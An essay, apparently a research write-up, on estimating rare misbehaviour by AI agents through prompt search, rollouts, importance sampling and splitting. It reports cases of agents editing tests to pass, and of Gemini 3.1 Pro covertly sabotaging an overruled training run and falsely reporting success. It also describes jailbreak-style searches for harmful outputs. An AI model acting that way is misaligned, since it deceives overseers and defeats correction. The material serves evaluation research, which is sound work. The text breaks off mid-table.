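If an agent cheats very rarely, counts from rollouts stay at zero for almost every prompt, so a search can't use them to find better prompts. The script likelihood still changes with every change in wording.

The script's likelihood also has a gradient. We can't differentiate through a whole rollout because it passes through a file system or a person. In a script, the environment's replies are fixed text, so the network does the whole calculation from prompt to score.

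Scoring a prompt takes much less work than running the agent, which for the bug-fix task would need three calls to the environment and a fresh copy of the files.

Finally, the score needs no judge. Judges make mistakes, and a search tends to find prompts that exploit those mistakes. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* reports a manual check of 201 judge verdicts on whether a chatbot had ignored a preference the user stated earlier. The judge caught 83% of the real failures, and 94% of the failures it reported were real. The researchers used a stronger model for the final scoring than for the search, so that errors exploited during the search wouldn't also inflate the final scores.

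### What raises the score

For an agent that cheats in 3% of runs, a prompt that made it cheat in every run would add only 3.5 nats to the bug-fix score of −200. A prompt can gain up to 196.5 more nats, over 98% of the possible gain, by bringing the agent's text closer to the script's. For an agent that cheats once in 100,000 runs, that share is still about 94%.

Some of that gain comes from matching the author's style. *BLOOM-WILT* took harmful replies written by four small models and scored each model's replies under the others. Gemma-4-E4B gave the tokens of its own replies a geometric mean probability of 44.0%, and the tokens of Llama-3.2-3B's replies only 7.7%. Over 400 tokens, that gap adds up to about 700 nats. If one model writes the script and another is under test, the search can raise the script's likelihood a lot just by changing how the agent writes.

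The easiest way to raise the score is to list the four scripted actions in the prompt and tell the agent to send them in order, which could bring the score close to zero. An evaluator would then learn that the agent carries out sabotage on request, which may be worth knowing, but not whether it cheats when the user wants an honest repair.

Running the agent does not by itself reveal that a prompt asked for the misbehaviour, because the agent will edit the test and a judge who looks only at its actions will count the run as cheating. The rubric has to exclude misbehaviour that the prompt requested. In *BLOOM-WILT*, for instance, the judge gives a lower rating if the tester's messages directly instruct the model to show the behaviour.

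Shortening the script reduces the problem of copying, but it also lets the search succeed without any misbehaviour. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) examines searches that only try to make a model begin its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. In one of its examples, the search raised the probability of the scripted opening above 60%, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. The decisive-token score for the bug-fix script has the same weakness, because it takes the edit command as given.

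### Prompts that tell the model what to say

Li and colleagues encountered the copying problem with single replies. They trained a language model, the *investigator*, to write a prompt x for any given response y. First they collected ordinary prompts and the target model's responses to them, and trained the investigator to recover the prompt from the response, which taught it to stay on the right topic. Then they had it write several prompts for each response and trained it to prefer those that gave the response a higher probability. Some of these training runs collapsed, and the investigator mostly wrote "repeat after me" followed by the response.

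They had anticipated a lack of variety, and their full objective has two further terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(x \mid y)\big] \;+\; \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x)\big]$$

Here p is the target model and q is the investigator. The β₁ term is the investigator's entropy, which is higher when it spreads its probability over many prompts. The β₂ term rewards fluency, because the target model gives gibberish a very low probability. If both weights are 1, the best possible investigator draws prompts in proportion to p(x) p(y | x), so the prompts it writes most often are those most likely to have come before the response in text from the target model.

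The fluency term also penalizes copying, since a prompt that contains the script is at least as improbable as the script's text. Suppose that copying the bug-fix script into the prompt raises log p(y | x) from −200 to about 0 and lowers log p(x) by about 200. With β₂ = 1, the gain and the loss cancel. Li and colleagues set β₂ to 0.1 in their experiment on web text. With that setting, the same copying would gain 200 nats and lose 20.

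A fluency term can also backfire by rewarding the repetition it is meant to suppress. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model gives it a high probability. *BLOOM-WILT* tried a fluency term in a related search and switched it off, partly for this reason.

To reduce repetition, Li and colleagues trained the investigator in rounds, each time penalising prompts that the earlier rounds would have written. This worked fairly well on web text, where the entropy rose from 0.40 after the first round to 1.43 for the four rounds combined, and the best prompt found for each response also improved on average. The new prompts used a topic heading or a few related facts to lead naturally into the target text.

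The results on harmful sentences are less reassuring. The first-round investigator got Llama 3.1 8B to produce 98.8% of the exact target sentences, counting the best of 25 prompts for each. Over the later rounds, the wording became far more varied, with entropy rising from 0.11 to 3.42 for the combination. But the strategy stayed the same, since the example prompts from all four rounds contain the target sentence and an instruction to reply with it.

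I would expect an agent script to make this worse.

 Hardly any natural request would make 400 exact tokens of commands and messages likely, so a prompt that spells them out has little competition.

### From a rubric to a response to a prompt

An evaluator usually cares about a kind of behaviour rather than one text, and a rubric can describe that behaviour. Li and colleagues first trained a model to write responses that a judge would accept as satisfying the rubric. They used the same entropy and fluency terms to keep the responses varied and plausible for the target model. They then used the string method to find prompts that make those responses likely.

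The two-stage method was compared with training the investigator directly on the judge's verdicts. The score was the log-probability that the judge gave to the desired verdict on the target's actual reply. The direct method scored −1.13 (a probability of about 0.32), no better than the investigator before this training, while the two-stage method scored −0.70 (about 0.50). The two-stage method probably did better because it gives useful feedback on prompts that don't yet work. The test is good evidence that likelihood helps a search even when the final goal is a judge's verdict, though it covers only one model and single replies.

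The two-stage prompts were more natural than the copied ones. To get the model to endorse a common misconception, the investigator asked questions near the topic without stating the false answer. With 25 attempts per misconception, the full method succeeded for 85% of them. However, the judge was sometimes lenient. One rubric required the claim that a vampire's bite turns you into a vampire. The investigator wrote as a character who had just been bitten, and the model continued the story. Li and colleagues list this as an elicited falsehood, although continuing a fictional story is not really a factual error.

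For an agent, the first stage would have to produce a complete trajectory, so it would need a live environment and an agent that cheats in it, perhaps one instructed to cheat. The second stage would search for ordinary instructions under which the tested agent does the same.

### Likelihood search against judged transcripts

*BLOOM-WILT* compares several ways of using the same amount of computing time. Its four target models have roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each conversation lasts three turns, and the target has no tools and interacts only with a simulated user. A larger model invents 100 scenarios for each behaviour, plays the user and rates the conversations out of 10. The paper reports the average rating as a percentage called *behaviour presence*. A conversation in which the model behaves well gets 10% or 20% rather than 0%.

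The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3.5-4B, and one behaviour, encouraging self-harm. The second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the same conversations.

| Method | What guides it | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the user's messages | Probability of a target reply | 31.7% | 33.4% |
| Eight attempts, keeping one | The judge's ratings, after the fact | 51.0% | 44.3% |
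| Tester that revises its strategy | Judged transcripts of earlier attempts | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Reweighted sampling of the replies | The model's own predictions when told to misbehave | 99.5% | 96.0% |

A single ordinary conversation per scenario scored 23.5%. Using the full budget to make a target reply likely raised the score by about 8 points, while trying again raised it by 27.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the likelihood search. It produced one conversation per scenario, whereas the methods that made several attempts could keep a highly rated one, so part of their lead comes from selection rather than better messages. The tester that learned from judged transcripts also lost more than 10 points under the second judge, which suggests that it had partly learned to produce what the first judge rated highly. The four methods still ranked in the same order. Across six combinations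 of model and behaviour, the likelihood searches over messages mostly did no better than repeated attempts.

Reweighted sampling leaves the user's messages alone and changes how the program picks the model's tokens. At each step, the program computes the model's predictions twice, once for the ordinary conversation and once with added instructions to show the behaviour. It then samples from a combination:

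$$p_{\text{mix}}(w) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ordinary}}(w)\; p_{\text{told to misbehave}}(w)^{\beta}$$

In this setting β was 1.5. Suppose a harmful continuation has probability 0.02 in the ordinary conversation and 0.95 under the added instructions, and the only alternative has probabilities 0.98 and 0.05. The mixture then gives the harmful continuation a probability of 0.63. Because the ordinary predictions still count, the method favours misbehaviour in wording that is more likely in the ordinary conversation.

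The 99.5% is not a behaviour rate, because the model doesn't choose its tokens this way in ordinary use. For one combination in a single-reply version of the test, it took 898 ordinary samples per scenario for the best one to match a reweighted reply on average. The other five combinations took between 11 and 491. Estimating a behaviour rate from reweighted samples requires a further correction for how the program drew them.

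These results come from small chat models, and most of the detail comes from one behaviour. They are still evidence against relying only on the likelihood of a target reply, because the search that did so performed worse than plain repetition, even with a dense score to guide it.

### Searching in live conversations

A search can also adapt each message to the target's previous answers. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* introduces EMBER, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model that plays the user in this way. Its average success rate was 45% for getting a model to abandon a correct answer, 19% for getting it to ignore a stated preference, and 77% for getting it to produce specified harmful text.

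The paper's summary contrasts these rates with static tests that find few or no failures. Static tests did find few or none on the first task, but on the second, fixed conversations exposed failures in 35% to 40% of cases for the three smaller models and 5% for the two larger ones. The fixed conversations averaged 25% across the five models, compared with 19% for EMBER, which found more failures than they did only in the larger models. There were 20 test conversations, so each one changes a rate by 5 percentage points. The third task had no static benchmark, but an untrained version of the simulated user succeeded in only 2% to 7% of cases.

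EMBER compares live testing with static testing. Its results don't show whether a judge's verdict is a better objective than a likelihood, because the training used both. In the first task, the reward was based on the log-probability of the phrase "I made a mistake" and close variants, computed on the live conversation. In the second, the reward was a judge's verdict. In the third, the reward for some models combined a judge's rating with the log-probability of the target text.

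The first task therefore scores a very short script on an on-policy history, and the search found a familiar exploit. Against Llama 3.1 8B, every message from the trained user said that the answer was wrong and demanded that the model acknowledge the mistake. In one conversation about the running time of binary search, the model's reply admitted a mistake, then repeated the correct formula for the best and average cases and added a wrong one for the worst. The success rule checks for the phrase admitting a mistake, so it can't distinguish a real change of position from a polite concession.

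Another problem with early versions of the two-turn search was that the trained user sent the same message in every turn and the target repeated itself too. The researchers therefore had to penalise overlap between consecutive messages, much as Li and colleagues penalised earlier strategies.

### Starting with a script and finishing with rollouts

Geisler and colleagues did compare the two objectives directly. They took existing search methods that make one scripted reply likely and changed the objective to the average verdict of a judge on the model's own replies. With J(y) as the judge's score for a reply y, a standard result in reinforcement learning gives the gradient of that average:

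$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[J(y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,J(y)\,\nabla_x \log P(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Both expectations are over replies sampled from the model. Following the gradient makes each sampled reply more likely in proportion to its score. If we replace the samples with the scripted reply and fix its score at 1, the right side becomes the gradient of the script's log-likelihood. Maximising a script's likelihood is therefore a special case in which the search uses no replies sampled from the model.

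Changing the objective raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 35% to 73%, and the rate rose for all five models tested. In these runs the same judge guided the search and scored the final results, which favours the judged objective. The rate also rose for all five models with a second search method, where a different judge guided the search, although for Llama 2 7B it only went from 17% to 22%.

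They still kept the scripted reply among the samples as a seed, because almost every reply sampled at the start is harmless and so the judged objective gives the search little signal. Once the model had produced a harmful reply of its own, they added that too. In one run that they plot step by step, the first harmful sample appeared at step 7, and the model's most probable reply became harmful at step 17. The script's likelihood rose in the early steps and fell after step 17, as the search moved towards replies the model was more likely to give.

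The model's own harmful replies accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, the success rate on Llama 3 8B stayed near 35%, even when the search included a random sample at each step. Adding these replies raised the rate to 56%, and also adding the model's most probable reply raised it to 73%.

The choice of seed mattered most against a strong defence. On a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist such attacks, attacks with the scripted objective succeeded 2% of the time and those with the judged objective 23%. When the seed was a harmful reply from the undefended model, the rate was 50%, measured only on requests where the attack had worked on the undefended model.

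All of this concerns single replies to harmful requests, from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Using the same approach to search for agent sabotage is a proposal. The evaluator would start with a script recorded in a live environment, preferably from a model closely related to the one under test, and search for prompts that raise its likelihood, penalising those that contain its text. The evaluator would also periodically run the agent with the current prompt. As soon as the agent committed sabotage without being told to in the prompt, the evaluator would replace the script with that rollout and start optimising for the judge's verdicts on new rollouts instead of likelihood. Transluce's propensity bound could also be used in the early phase, since it counts many forms of the behaviour.

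The proposal could fail in the first phase if the search improves the match in wording for a long time without making sabotage any more common. Frequent rollouts limit the wasted time. If the score has risen by 50 nats and the agent hasn't cheated in a hundred runs, the evaluator has good reason to change the script.

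## Measuring misbehaviour with on-policy rollouts

To find out how often an agent misbehaves, an evaluator can give it the task and count. For the bug-fix task, this takes four steps:

1. The evaluator makes a fresh copy of the file system and passes on the user's request.
2. The agent works in the live environment until it finishes or reaches the step limit.
3. A judge reads the trajectory and decides from the rubric whether the agent cheated.
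4. The evaluator repeats this n times and divides the number of cheating runs by n.

With on-policy rollouts, every way of cheating counts as often as the agent uses it. The agent also generates its own history, so if it attempts an honest repair, fails and then cheats, the run contains the real error message and the agent's reasoning about it. The evaluator doesn't need log-probabilities, so the method also works on closed models.

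### A count of covert sabotage

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used this procedure in a fictional AI laboratory. The agent is the lab's main research assistant, and the team is about to train away a model's internal representations of introspection. Messages in the workspace show that the agent objected and that the project lead overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the training program would load a cached file without checking it. It put a file of zeros in the cache, so the training removed nothing, and then reported that the run had completed successfully. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked about it directly.

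Twelve models each went through this scenario 20 times, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of them did interfere without permission, but they told the team.

Gemini didn't always use the cache file of zeros. In other runs it edited configuration files, rewrote production code, or changed the training program and made up the expected results. An evaluator who scored only a script about the cache file would have missed these other methods.

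Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model misbehaves. If the behaviour appears in 11 of 20 runs, the Wilson confidence interval, which Lynch and colleagues use in their charts, runs from about 34% to 74%. If it never appears, the upper limit is about 16%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but can't rank the models. They also developed the scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might have a weakness that this version doesn't reveal.

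### What rollouts leave unsolved

A rollout removes the scripted actions, but someone still has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, supply an environment and choose the task.

Judges raise false alarms. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests for the UK's AI Security Institute in which the judge, a language model, flagged some runs as attempts to sabotage safety research. People read a sample of the flagged runs and found that every run in the sample was a false alarm.

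False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in one run in 10,000, and the judge catches every case but also flags one honest run in 1,000. In 30,000 runs, the judge will flag about 3 real cases and 30 false alarms, so the raw count is eleven times too high. A person can correct this by reading the 33 flagged transcripts. Missed cases would be harder to find, because they would be among the nearly 30,000 transcripts the judge didn't flag. The evaluator can estimate how many the judge misses by testing it on transcripts known to contain misbehaviour. If it catches 80% of those, the evaluator can divide the confirmed rate by 0.8, provided the known cases are about as hard to spot as the agent's own.

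Simulated environments can shift the rate too. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for scheming by agents, uses GPT-4o to simulate the output of every tool, because real web services change or disappear. All the tested models get the same simulator, which makes comparison fairer. But the behaviour rate also depends on how likely the environment is to return each output, and here GPT-4o determines that. In the bug-fix example, the agent cheated in 3% of runs when three quarters of its repairs worked and in 5% when only a quarter did. A simulator that reports successful repairs too often would therefore make the measured rate of cheating too low.

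In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, which it did more often than any other model. It sabotaged the work covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there are too few runs to conclude much from the difference. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that the model's suspicion and its sabotage both come from recognising the scenario as a test. A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does.

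More realistic software helps somewhat. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* compared Petri, the open-source tool Lynch and colleagues used for their simulations, with a version that imitates real deployment more closely. In the new version, all the tested models remarked less often that they were being evaluated. The simulated runs came close to real deployment data on ordinary tasks, but could still be told apart from it on sabotage scenarios. The paper suggests that this may be partly unavoidable, because an opportunity to sabotage safety research is itself a clue that the scenario is a test.

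### How many rollouts it takes

If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no case in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one case:

$$n \;=\; \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, it takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By the same calculation, if n runs contain no case, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 runs without a case only show that the rate is probably below 1%.

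Measuring the rate of a misbehaviour takes far more runs than seeing it once. An evaluator needs about 100 cases to get a standard error of 10% of the rate.

| True rate | Runs for a 95% chance of one case | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 99 | 3,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

Comparing two versions of an agent also takes many runs. If further training doubles the agent's misbehaviour rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the evaluator needs about 23,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

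Each run of the bug-fix task contains 400 tokens of actions, so 30,000 runs take 12 million tokens, which is affordable. An agent that takes 500 steps of 200 tokens each writes 100,000 tokens per run, or 3 billion tokens over 30,000 runs. The evaluator also has to pay for the judge and for 30,000 fresh copies of the environment.

How the runs are spread over tasks affects whether an evaluator sees any misbehaviour. If an agent cheats in 10% of runs on one task in a thousand and never on the others, its average rate is one in 10,000. An evaluator who runs 30,000 different tasks once each will probably see a few cases, while one who picks a single task at random and runs it 30,000 times will almost certainly see none.

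### Sampling from a worse-behaved agent

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by letting a different agent do the task. This agent, the proposal, misbehaves often, and the evaluator corrects for the difference afterwards:

1. Choose a proposal agent, for example the tested model with an added instruction to cheat.
2. Let it work in the live environment and have the judge label each trajectory.
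3. For each trajectory that the judge flags, compute the log-probability of the agent's tokens under the tested model, without the added instruction, and subtract their log-probability under the proposal.
4. Exponentiate the difference to get the importance weight, add up the weights of the flagged trajectories, and divide by the total number of runs.

As a formula, with trajectories drawn from the proposal q, the estimate is

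$$\hat R \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\tau_i)\, w(\tau_i), \qquad w(\tau) = \frac{P(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

The estimate is correct on average if the proposal has some chance of producing every misbehaving trajectory that the tested agent could produce. Runs without misbehaviour need no weight, because J is 0 for them.

If both agents face the same environment, its factors again cancel. With π for the tested agent and π_q for the proposal, this leaves

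$$w(\tau) \;=\; \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_q(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The weight is therefore a ratio of two teacher-forced likelihoods. Each is calculated in the same way as the likelihood of a script, but the text is now sampled from a known distribution and the score is relative to that distribution. Suppose the proposal model generates a trajectory in which it cheats. It assigns the trajectory a log-probability of −192 nats, and the tested model assigns the same tokens −200 nats. The weight is e⁻⁸, or about 0.00034. Both models assign the exact wording an extremely low probability, but most of that improbability cancels in the ratio.

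In practice, the added instruction can make the weights too small to be useful. If the proposal writes "as instructed, I'll change the test" in its reasoning, the tested model, which wasn't given that instruction, will assign that sentence almost no probability. The run then adds almost nothing to the estimate, even if the tested model might well take the same actions. The calculation can't leave out the reasoning, because each action's probability depends on it.

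### Why the weights become unstable

The weight of a long trajectory is a product of many ratios. Under the proposal, the ratio at each step averages 1. Suppose its square averages 1.1, which is a fairly good match between the two agents, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 per step. If the steps are independent, the averages of the squares multiply:

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] \;=\; 1.1^{100} \;\approx\; 13{,}800$$

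The average weight after 100 steps is still 1, but hardly any weights are near 1. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, half of the weights are below 0.009, and a few enormous ones bring the average up to 1. Most experiments will not sample any of these enormous weights. Real steps are not independent, so 0.009 is only an illustration, but the weight still has to be multiplied across steps.

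What counts for the estimate is the spread of the weights among misbehaving trajectories. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance accordingly. Let r be the proposal's own rate of misbehaviour. Divided by the square of the true rate, the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)}{R^2} \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

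The first term is large when the proposal rarely misbehaves. The second contains χ², which is zero if the proposal misbehaves in the same ways and in the same proportions as the tested agent, and grows as the two differ more.

If the true rate of misbehaviour is one in 10,000, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes a million ordinary rollouts. With a proposal that misbehaves in half its runs, the same precision takes 100 runs if χ² is zero. If χ² is 99, it takes about 20,000 runs, a fiftieth as many as with ordinary rollouts. If χ² is 13,800, it takes 2.8 million runs, more than with ordinary rollouts.

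A bad proposal can also look reliable. Suppose the tested agent cheats in one run in 10,000, deleting the test in nine tenths of those runs and editing it in the rest. The proposal edits the test in half its runs and deletes it in one run in 10,000. Over 1,000 runs, the proposal has a 90% chance of never deleting the test. The evaluator then sees about 500 edits with similar weights and a stable estimate of one in 100,000, which is a tenth of the true rate. In most of the remaining experiments, a single deletion raises the estimate to about nine times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased, so these errors average out over many repeated experiments, but an evaluator usually runs only one.

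One safeguard is to flip a coin before each run to decide whether the proposal or the tested agent does the whole task. If each weight's denominator is the average of the two agents' probabilities, no weight can exceed 2, so the evaluator needs at most about twice as many runs as with ordinary rollouts. This limits the extra runs needed, but the deletion in the example would still be about as hard to find as with ordinary sampling.

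### Importance sampling on language models

The largest tests of this method so far concern single answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first asked five open-weight chat models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 samples per question, the judge had flagged at least one answer to 74% of them. Some of that rise could come from the judge's errors. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag about 63% of the questions at least once even if no answer were harmful. Still, sampling one answer per question clearly gives little information about rare failures.

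The proposals are unsafe versions of the tested model, made by activation steering. This method averages the network's internal activations on safe examples and on unsafe examples, then adds the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model writes. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the model further from its normal behaviour, which makes the importance weights worse.

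To limit this, they mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or let the steered model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. Once the original takes over, both probabilities are the same, so every ratio is 1 and the product stops growing. They chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point on a tenth of the questions and used the same settings for the rest.

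With 1,000 samples per question, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison excludes questions for which ordinary sampling never found a harmful answer, so it can't confirm the estimates for the rarest cases.

Because these estimates took less compute, it was also practical to measure how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to trick the tested model. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³ under the most harmful rephrasing. The lower estimate is far below what they could check with ordinary samples, but jumps of this size occurred for many questions. Even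 an accurate rate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds when users ask for the same thing in their own words.

Angell and colleagues did not test agents. They write down the weight for a conversation with a simulated user, in which only the two models' factors remain, but leave this case to future work. The handover looks especially useful for agents. An unsafe agent could take the first few steps before the tested agent takes over, so the weight would include only those steps. With a second moment of 1.1 per step, five steps give 1.6, compared with 13,800 for 100 steps. This only works if the misbehaviour depends on what happens early in the run.

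Yang and colleagues target much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. They train the proposal by changing the model's weights instead of steering its activations. They use a *surrogate*, a differentiable score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, so they don't need examples of the event. Training raises the surrogate and penalises the proposal for departing from the original model. The penalty gets stronger when the importance weights become too uneven.

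The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion). When estimating how likely particular tokens were to appear, for probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, using 128 samples per estimate kept the error within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs on average. That is a wide margin, but 128 ordinary samples would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

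Agents motivate this work, but the method is not tested on them. One example is an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A suitable surrogate would be the probability of the delete command alone. This surrogate also favours runs in which the agent lacks the permissions, but those only waste samples, since the judge discards them later. Yang and colleagues consider it much worse for a surrogate to favour only part of the event, because the proposal may then neglect the rest. The likelihood of one sabotage script has this fault, since it pulls the proposal towards one form of sabotage and leaves the others with very large weights.

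### Splitting a rare event into stages

*Splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. The evaluator picks a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the event, and sets increasing thresholds for it. The probability of the event is the probability of passing the first threshold, times the probability of passing the second after passing the first, and so on. At each stage, the evaluator drops the samples that fall short, copies those that pass, and varies the copies to restore the original number of samples.

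*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to answers that run far too long or repeat themselves endlessly. Its method, RARETRAP, uses a small second model to draw random 40-token prompts. It sends 1,000 of them to the tested model, keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers, and makes small changes to those prompts. It accepts a change only if the answer still exceeds the threshold. Each further stage needs 900 new answers.

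For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. About a third of the prompts in the last set reached 20,000, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The estimate used 3,700 answers. The same number of ordinary samples would contain about one such case, too few to estimate a rate. RARETRAP needs only the model's answers, not log-probabilities, so it could test Claude and GPT-5.4.

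Eshra and colleagues checked the method against ordinary sampling in four settings, and the average estimates fell within the expected range. They make no claims about accuracy at much lower probabilities. The rates also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote overlong answers to 54.5% of the prompts it supplied itself, but to 0.93% of the prompts from a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading such numbers as rates in deployment.

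*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting on the internal activations of very small models to estimate the probabilities of single output tokens. The method generally beat the strongest alternative when underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the alternative could perform better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator auditing catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

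Neither study tested agents, but splitting could be applied to one. Suppose an agent opens the test file in 10% of runs, edits it in 5% of those, and then hides the edit from the user in 2% of those, for an overall rate of one in 10,000. The evaluator runs the agent 1,000 times, saves the complete state of the environment in the 100 or so runs that reach the test file, and starts 1,000 new continuations from those states. The evaluator then starts another 1,000 continuations from the runs with an edit. The three stages would yield about 100, 50 and 20 cases, enough for a standard error of roughly 28% of the overall rate. Ordinary rollouts would need about 130,000 complete runs for the same precision. The true error would be somewhat larger, because continuations from the same saved state resemble each other.

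A file system is easy to copy, but a human user and most live web services are not copyable. The stages also have to suit the behaviour. If the first stage is opening the test, an agent that deletes the test without opening it never passes that stage, and its cheating goes uncounted. Progress towards an overlong answer can be measured token by token, but deception may have no such gradual measure. A judge could rate how suspicious each unfinished run looks, but if the agent decides to deceive only at the last moment, there would be nothing suspicious to rate before then.

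### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach avoids both weights and stages. The evaluator takes the tested model and a less safe version of it, and mixes their logits:

$$z_{\alpha} \;=\; \alpha\, z_{\text{tested}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{unsafe}}$$

The mixture is the unsafe model at α = 0 and the tested model at α = 1. The evaluator samples from several mixtures in which misbehaviour is still common, fits a line to the logarithm of the misbehaviour rate against α, and extends it to α = 1. If the rates are 10%, 1% and 0.1% at α = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the estimate at α = 1 is about 0.03%. A few thousand samples would be enough for this estimate.

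The method has worked on single harmful requests to Qwen 3 4B, where the unsafe model was a copy that no longer tends to refuse. It needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to sort requests into those the model complies with at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it never complies with. It also did better than importance sampling. But a method can sort requests well and still get their compliance rates wrong. Only empirical evidence supports the straight line, and the relationship may be curved for other models and behaviours.

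The more serious objection is that the two models may misbehave in different ways. Suppose the unsafe model always edits the test, while the tested model mostly deletes it. As the unsafe model's share grows, edits become more common but deletions don't. The extrapolated line then estimates the tested model's rate of editing, which can be a small part of its cheating. Importance sampling has the same weakness, but unlike extrapolation, it gives the rare deletion the correct weight when one is sampled.

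Mixtures can act in a live environment like any other agent, so in principle the method isn't limited to single answers. But a small change in the mixture can change which files an agent opens and which errors it encounters, so there is less reason to expect a straight line.

### Starting from a scripted opening

Evaluators can also combine a script with rollouts. They write the first part of a trajectory, in which the agent has already begun to misbehave, and then let the model continue freely. A hundred continuations may be enough for a useful count of how often the model keeps misbehaving, because the script already includes the unlikely step of starting to misbehave.

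*excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a forum post that quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes a test of this kind that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview. The model received trajectories that already contained small actions compromising safety research, and it carried on with them more often than earlier models did. Its written reasoning also became a less faithful account of what it was doing, much more so than in the earlier models.

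The test measures how likely the model is to continue misbehaving once the history contains the first misdeeds, but not how often it would produce such a history by itself. These two rates can rank models differently. Suppose model A continues the sabotage in 20% of cases but starts it in one run in a million, while model B continues it in 5% of cases and starts it in one run in 1,000. Model A looks four times worse in the test, but B completes the sabotage 250 times as often in ordinary use.

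Multiplying the rate at which the agent reaches a situation by the rate at which it misbehaves after a scripted opening gives the wrong answer when the script is not typical of how the agent gets there. In the bug-fix example, the agent opened the test file in 20% of runs and edited it in 10% of those. In half of the runs where it opened the file, the agent might have suspected that the test was wrong and edited it 19% of the time, while in the other half it was only looking around and edited it 1% of the time. An author who scripts the second kind of opening would estimate the rate at 20% × 1%, or 0.2%, when the true rate for this route is 20% × 10%, or 2%. An evaluator can avoid this error by continuing from histories that the agent reached in its own runs, as splitting does.

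There is no sharp line between a scripted opening and an ordinary task. In the sabotage test by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini found messages, supplied by the simulation, in which it had supposedly objected to the experiment weeks earlier. Gemini chose every action in the run, but its rate of 11 in 20 applies to an agent given that scripted history.

For some deployments, the conditional rate is the one an evaluator needs. Companies may have one model take over unfinished work from another, and an attacker may get control of an agent for a few steps. In those cases the earlier actions actually come from outside the model, and the evaluator needs to know whether the model continues them.

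## What likelihoods on fixed transcripts can still show

Log-likelihoods on fixed transcripts carry some information about how agents act when run. The best evidence comes from Fujikawa and colleagues, who wanted to find out, without running each agent, which ones behave alike.

Every agent under study scores the same recorded actions, and they then subtract each agent's own mean from its scores. In this made-up example, three agents give log-probabilities to the same three recorded actions:

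| Agent | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Mean | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −5 | −3 | −3 | +2, −2, 0 |
| B | −11 | −15 | −13 | −13 | +2, −2, 0 |
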